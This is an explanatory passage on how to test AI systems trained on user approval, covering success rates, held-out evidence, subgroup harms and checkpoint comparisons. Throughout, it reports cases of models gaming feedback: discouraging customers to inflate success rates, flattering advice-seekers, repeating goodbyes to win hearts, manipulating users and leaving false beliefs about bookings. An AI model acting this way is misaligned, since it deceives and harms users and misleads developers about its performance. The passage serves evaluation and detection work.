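The tester has to count every request, including those the user abandoned. Suppose an agent can complete only 50 of 100 requested bookings, and it talks 40 of the other 50 customers out of travelling. If the company counts only the 60 remaining requests, the agent's success rate seems to rise from 50% to 83%. The model that learned to discourage bookings under the veto would look better on this measure.

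In the therapy and politics environments, and in most personal advice, no record contains the right answer, and users can't supply it either. *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), Stanford University's summary of work by Cheng and colleagues, reports that participants rated the flattering and unflattering models as equally objective. A tester can ask experts to judge a sample of the advice, or follow up with users after several months, but experts disagree and many users won't reply. The test can also miss harm that takes longer to appear than the tester can wait.

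### When approval rises and outcomes don't

In a single version of a system, user approval may be weakly related to outcomes for reasons unrelated to training. For example, users may never have been good judges of the task. Tracking both measures as training continues is more informative.

The tester saves the model at regular intervals during training and plots user approval and outcomes for each saved version. At first both will often rise, because a better answer usually pleases people. If approval keeps rising after outcomes have levelled off or begun to fall, the later gains in approval come from something other than better work. The developer can then go back to the last version saved before outcomes stopped improving.

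Varying only the weight on user reactions makes their effect clearer. Meta's three versions differed only in this weight. As it increased, heart reactions rose and helpfulness fell. This is much stronger evidence that the weight caused the changes than a comparison of two releases that differ in many ways. OpenAI could have learned more about its update by training one version with every change except the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback.

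People also have to read the conversations whose predicted approval rose most. Han and colleagues found the repeated goodbyes partly by reading, and a chart of hearts and helpfulness could not have shown what the model was doing. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something that did not appear in its charts, although they couldn't say exactly what it was.

The outcome measure must not be used to train the system. In Meta's experiment, the helpfulness score was one of the training rewards, so its decline was a clear warning. A rise would have been weak evidence of improvement, because the model might have learned to exploit that score too.

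This test can miss harm to a minority. If outcomes improve from 60% to 65% for 98% of users but fall from 60% to 10% for the rest, the average still rises to 63.9%, and approval rises with it. The tester therefore has to repeat the comparison within the groups from the first test. If a group has only a few hundred members, its outcomes may be too noisy to show anything except a very large drop.

### Holding back users and feedback

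Machine learning researchers usually test a model on data it hasn't trained on. For user reactions, this means keeping some people's reactions out of training and checking whether those people also like the system. If they don't, the system has learned the habits of the users it trained on.

But passing this test is weak evidence of good behaviour, because a system can please new users by flattering them, and the withheld users may have the same weaknesses as everyone else. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the model never met the same situation twice, and it still manipulated new users. Meta's heart predictor also did well on new data. Its scores for ten earlier models correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that those models produced among real users, yet training on it led to the goodbyes.

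Withholding a different kind of evidence from training is more useful. The developer might train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback and withhold ratings given after the outcome is known, private notes like those in *ThoughtTrace*, or experts' judgments. A system that exploits the weaknesses of thumbs feedback should do worse on the withheld evidence, unless that evidence has the same weaknesses. A late rating has them, for example, if the user still believes a false claim that a booking was made.

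Withheld evidence becomes a less reliable test once a company uses it to choose between versions of a system. If the company trains 20 versions and releases the one with the best late ratings, it selects for whatever raises those ratings, including mistakes that users still make months afterwards. It also needs some evidence that it uses only for a final check.

A company can also test these systems with the random control group it needs for measuring preference shifts, provided that the group's members use a system that has never trained on reactions. The group has to be large enough to include the rare users whom a model might target. Its members talk to people who use the new version, so the comparison may understate effects that spread between people.
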